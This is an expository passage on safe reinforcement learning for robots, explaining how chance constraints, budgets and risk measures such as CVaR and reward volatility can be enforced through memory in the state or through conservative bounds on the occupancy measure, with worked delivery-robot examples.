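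Rewards can also be rare. When Schmid and colleagues trained neural networks on their safety problem, the reward for success came only at the end of a run, and only if the robot reached its target safely. They therefore trained in three stages. The robot first learned to reach the target from random starting points, with a large reward for success. It then practised from its real starting point. Finally, the algorithm adjusted the reward until the success probability was about right.

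Reinforcement learning took between 91 and 132 minutes, depending on the layout, while dynamic programming took less than two minutes for one value of the reward. Dynamic programming has to repeat its calculation for several values, but it was still faster on this small problem. The computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Schmid and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be more practical for larger systems.

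The added memory sometimes makes learning easier. Sootla and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, PPO with an adjustable penalty, to swing up a pendulum under a limit on expected cost. The algorithm had trouble converging when the state omitted the remaining budget. When they added it and kept the same settings, the estimated mean cost almost never exceeded the limit. They found a similar but smaller benefit on a navigation task with a more advanced algorithm. Each comparison used only three training runs per method, and they acknowledge that tuning could improve PPO without the added memory. Raising the budget gradually during training, as Simmer does, required more data because the robot in effect learned a series of policies.

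### Carrying the memory into use

A robot trained with memory still needs it after training ends. The controller in Schmid and colleagues' 2026 paper keeps a running total of the cost in software. For the safety guarantee to hold, the controller adds the cost assigned to each grid cell instead of the cost the robot actually incurs, so the running total can differ from the true one.

A controller that tracks real costs has to measure them during operation, even if a simulator supplied them during training. Small measurement errors accumulate as rounding errors do. The memory also has to persist through a restart, because a robot that resets its budget after using 80 of its 100 units can use 180 in a single run.

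## Stricter constraints that stay within the occupancy measure

If adding memory to the state makes an MDP too large, a designer can keep the original state and use a stricter requirement that is a function of the occupancy measure. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. Every policy that satisfies the stricter requirement also satisfies the intended one, so the safety guarantee holds, but it may rule out good policies that satisfy only the intended one.

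A conservative approximation inevitably excludes some safe policies. A function of the occupancy measure has the same value for all policies with the same occupancy measure, so if one of them is unsafe, the approximation must exclude them all. With a budget of 1 for two deliveries, it must exclude *switch*, which never overspends, because *stick* has the same occupancy measure and overspends in half its shifts.

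### Counting unsafe steps

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters a set $U$ of unsafe states. Let $N$ be the number of time steps that a run spends in $U$. A failed run has $N\ge1$ and a safe run has $N=0$, so the probability of failure is at most the average of $N$:

$$\Pr(\text{fail})\le\mathbb{E}[N]=\sum_t\Pr(S_t\in U)=\sum_{s\in U}\sum_a q(s,a).$$

Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. When the events are failures at each time step, this sum is linear in the undiscounted occupancy measure, and keeping it at or below $\delta$ guarantees a failure probability of at most $\delta$.

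The bound equals the failure probability multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a failed run. If 5% of runs fail and each failed run has ten unsafe steps, the bound is 50%. The bound is exact if no run has more than one unsafe step, for example because the first failure ends the run.

The bound becomes loose when unsafe steps cluster in the same runs. Long runs leave more time for this, and Schmid and colleagues describe the approximation as especially conservative for them, but length alone does not make it loose. If each of 100 steps is unsafe with probability 0.05%, independently of the others, the bound is 5% and the true probability is 4.9%.

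Counting entries into $U$ instead of steps spent there, as is done when unsafe states are absorbing, often helps. The expected number of entries is still a linear upper bound on the probability of failure, and it is loose only when runs enter $U$ more than once. If each failed run makes a single ten-step visit, the bound is exactly 5%.

With discounting, the limit has to be lower. The last step $T$ has weight $\gamma^T$, so the discounted number of unsafe steps must be at most $\gamma^T\delta$. For $\gamma=0.99$, $T=100$ and $\delta=5\%$, that is 1.8%.

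A similar constraint is too lenient rather than too strict. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) averages the probability of being safe over all time steps and requires this average to be at least $1-\delta$. According to the paper, this is necessary for the whole trajectory to be safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, but not sufficient. With 100 steps and $\delta=5\%$, the constraint permits an average of five unsafe steps per run, so every run can contain an unsafe step. To guarantee that a run is safe with probability at least 95%, the average probability of being unsafe would have to be at most 0.05%.

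### Dividing the risk among time steps

Constrained dynamic programming could originally handle only constraints that add up over steps, as the objective does. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, extended it to joint chance constraints with the help of Boole's inequality. The magazine Tech Briefs explains the central idea, risk allocation, which splits the joint constraint into one constraint per step and divides the permitted risk among them:

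$$\Pr(S_t\in U)\le\delta_t\ \text{ for every }t,\qquad \sum_t\delta_t\le\delta.$$

Equal shares can waste most of the permitted risk. Suppose a run has 20 steps and a limit of 5%, and the only danger is a narrow gap that the robot passes at step 12 with a 4% risk of collision. Equal shares allow only 0.25% per step, so the robot can't go through the gap, although it could if step 12 were given the whole 5%.

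Cordiano and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Ono and Williams that adjusts the shares iteratively. A linear program can instead limit only the sum and leave the optimiser to choose the shares. Ono's dynamic program does something similar by applying the same penalty to every unsafe step. Even with the best shares, a ten-step visit to unsafe states is counted ten times.

Boole's inequality can also divide risk among several limits at the same step. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) reviews this method for normally distributed noise, where each share of the risk corresponds to a safety margin. Suppose a robot drives between two shelves, and its sideways position has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Shares of 2.5% each require a planned distance of 19.6 cm from both shelves. Shares of 4.9% and 0.1% require 16.5 cm from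 the first shelf and 30.9 cm from the second, which is better if the robot has to pass close to the first. Another method keeps a whole confidence ellipsoid of the noise within the limits, but according to the paper, this is generally more conservative.

### What the approximation costs

In an earlier example, a shift fails if either of its two deliveries is fast, and at least half of all shifts must succeed. Each slow delivery takes one extra unit of time. The stricter constraint based on Boole's inequality allows an average of at most half a fast delivery per shift.

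| Method | Average time lost per shift |
|---|---|
| Exact constraint, with memory | 1 |
| Exact constraint, without memory | 1.41 |
| Boole's inequality | 1.5 |

The gap between 1.5 and 1.41 comes from the loose bound. A designer can close this gap by relaxing the limit to 0.59 fast deliveries and choosing each speed independently, but must then check the resulting policy, because the constraint no longer guarantees safety. The gap between 1.41 and 1 comes from the policy's lack of memory, and a policy without memory cannot close it under any limit.

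In Schmid and colleagues' vehicle test, the method based on Boole's inequality had a 4% higher cost than the method with the one-bit flag. They had tuned both methods to the same actual success probability, so the difference is due only to the missing memory. Enforcing the inequality as a strict limit would have led to a cost at least as high.

Learning algorithms can also estimate the failure probability directly from complete runs. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives theoretical bounds showing that this gives a better trade-off between performance and safety than limits on cumulative cost, and its experiments support this. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a limit on a suitable sum of costs can imply a joint chance constraint but is not equivalent to it. Their algorithm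 accepts any bounded function of the trajectory as a constraint. It records whether each run was safe and uses the result to adjust the probabilities of all the actions in that run.

Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the constraint violation during training stays below a bound that depends on the estimates' bias and on a sampling error. For a 5% failure limit, keeping that sampling error below one percentage point over 1,000 updates, with 99% confidence, takes at least 233,000 runs per update. They trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone that worked on the real machines without further training, though they acknowledge that this implementation did not meet all the theorem's assumptions. The search may also end at a local optimum.

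### Budgets and Markov's inequality

For a nonnegative total cost $C$ and a threshold $d$, a run that reaches $d$ costs at least $d$, and every other run costs at least 0. The average cost is therefore at least $d\Pr(C\ge d)$, which gives Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(C\ge d)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{d}.$$

Limiting the expected cost to 1 keeps the probability of reaching a cost of 100 at or below 1%. The bound is exact only if every run costs either 0 or 100. A policy that costs 50 on every run never reaches 100, but its expected cost is 50 times the limit.

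Suppose a robot makes 200 deliveries per shift, each fast delivery has a cost of 1, and the robot should drive fast as often as this requirement allows.

| Method | Average fast deliveries per shift |
|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 1 |
| Same probability of driving fast on each delivery, chosen independently | about 83 |
| No fast driving after the 99th delivery | 99 |
| Exact constraint, with memory | about 100 |

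Markov's inequality gives such a loose bound because it must hold for every policy with the same average. A robot that drives fast with probability 1% on each delivery, independently, has almost no chance of making 100 fast deliveries in a shift. Another robot makes 100 fast deliveries, at random positions, in 2% of its shifts and none in the others. It violates the requirement but has the same occupancies at every step as the first robot, so any conservative approximation based on occupancies has to exclude both.

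The third method is also a conservative approximation. It forbids fast driving at fixed time steps, so it is a zero-occupancy constraint on the per-time-step measure. It works well here because the robot can choose when to drive fast. If urgent orders arrived at random during the shift, the method would forbid fast driving for those that arrived late, even when most of the budget was left.

### The risk of a single step

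For the variance of a discounted return $G$, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, use the variance of the reward in single steps. Pick a run at random and then one of its steps, choosing step $t$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The occupancy measure, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, gives the distribution of the state and action at that step. It therefore determines the variance $\nu^2$ of the reward there, which Bisi and colleagues call reward volatility. They prove that

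$$\operatorname{Var}(G)\le\frac{\nu^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Their proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The law of total variance also shows how large the gap is:

$$\nu^2=(1-\gamma)^2\operatorname{Var}(G)+\mathbb{E}[\text{variance of the reward within a run}].$$

For two undiscounted deliveries, we pick each with probability 1/2, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ becomes $2^2=4$:

| | Independent | Switch | Stick |
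|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the cost of one delivery | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Part of it within shifts | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bound on the variance of the total cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True variance of the total cost | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The bound is exact when the reward is constant within each run. It is loose when gains and losses within a run cancel. In an example from Bisi and colleagues with $\gamma=0.9$, gains and losses of about 10 alternate and cancel exactly after discounting. The return has zero variance, but the bound is about 11,100. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across steps, the bound at $\gamma=0.99$ is 199 times the true variance.

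Bisi and colleagues see volatility's sensitivity to fluctuations within a run as an advantage, since banks check trading positions daily. In a simulated portfolio with an asset that could default, minimising volatility reduced the variance of the return about as well as minimising that variance directly. Volatility also has a linear Bellman equation, which let them adapt a standard trust-region algorithm. A limit on volatility is not convex, and neither is a limit on the variance of the total. However, fixing a guess $m$ of the mean and limiting the average of $(r-m)^2$ gives a linear constraint that is at least as strict as the limit on volatility.

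When costs are steady, using the per-step variance can also give a tighter bound than Markov's inequality. Suppose the cost per step has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01, with $\gamma=0.99$. The discounted total cost then has mean 50 and a standard deviation of at most 10. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality bounds the probability that the total reaches 100 at 3.8%, compared with 50% from Markov's inequality.

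A similar bound holds for CVaR, because averaging the steps of a run evens out extremes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le\frac{\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\text{cost of one step})}{1-\gamma}.$$

The per-step CVaR constraint of Lee and colleagues therefore limits the CVaR of whole runs, but often only loosely. For the two deliveries at $\varepsilon=1/2$, the bound is 2 for all three policies, but only *stick* reaches it.

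### Penalties on the occupancy measure

Zhang, Bedi and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain*, subtract a penalty $\rho(q_\gamma)$, which they call caution, from the expected reward. The "dual domain" is the linear program over occupancy measures. Their penalties control different things:

| Penalty | Convex? | What a low value ensures | What can still happen |
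|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic barrier on time outside a safe set | Yes | A small average share of discounted time outside it | Every run leaves it briefly |
| Largest exposure to any of several danger areas | Yes | Little average time in each area | A few runs stay in one for a long time |
| Variance of single-step reward | No | A bound on the variance of the return | Rare large losses |
| Divergence from demonstrated behaviour | Yes | Expected costs close to those of the demonstrations | Much greater tail risk |

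Zhang and colleagues write that caution evaluates the entire path of states rather than a sum along it, but it does so only on average over runs. If the demonstrations came from *switch*, the policy *stick* would therefore have zero divergence from them.

For convex penalties, the number of samples the algorithm needs grows almost linearly with the number of state-action pairs, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. On a ten-by-ten grid, the variance penalty gave a similar average return with less variation between runs. In another test, the demonstrations came from a task with a heavy penalty for entering one area. The new task did not have this penalty, but the cautious policy still avoided the area.

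Small changes to the penalty can also produce probabilistic guarantees. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider several agents with a shared limit $h(s)\le0$, such as buildings that must together keep the voltage of a power network within bounds. Most algorithms use $h(s)$ itself as the penalty, which limits only its average, so being far below the limit at some times offsets exceeding it at others. Tabas and colleagues propose two replacements, where $\alpha$ is a tolerance and the probability and CVaR refer to a random step, as for volatility:

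- The penalty $\mathbf 1[h(s)\ge\alpha]-\delta$ enforces $\Pr(h(s)\ge\alpha)\le\delta$.
- The penalty $(h(s)-\alpha)^+-\delta$ enforces $\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(h(s))\le\alpha+\delta/\varepsilon$.

The second follows from the threshold formula for CVaR, with $\alpha$ as the threshold. Tabas and colleagues estimated the best threshold, which is the value-at-risk, from a preliminary training run with $\alpha=0$.

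Neither guarantee limits the probability that a run ever fails. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, every run can spend its first ten steps above the tolerance. But Markov's inequality implies that at most 20% of runs can spend half or more of their discounted time above it.

In simulations, two agents had to approach targets that they could not both reach safely. The first modified penalty led to a safe joint policy faster than the original penalty did. With the second, the bound on CVaR reached its target and was nearly exact. The original penalty kept CVaR lower than necessary, which reduced reward.
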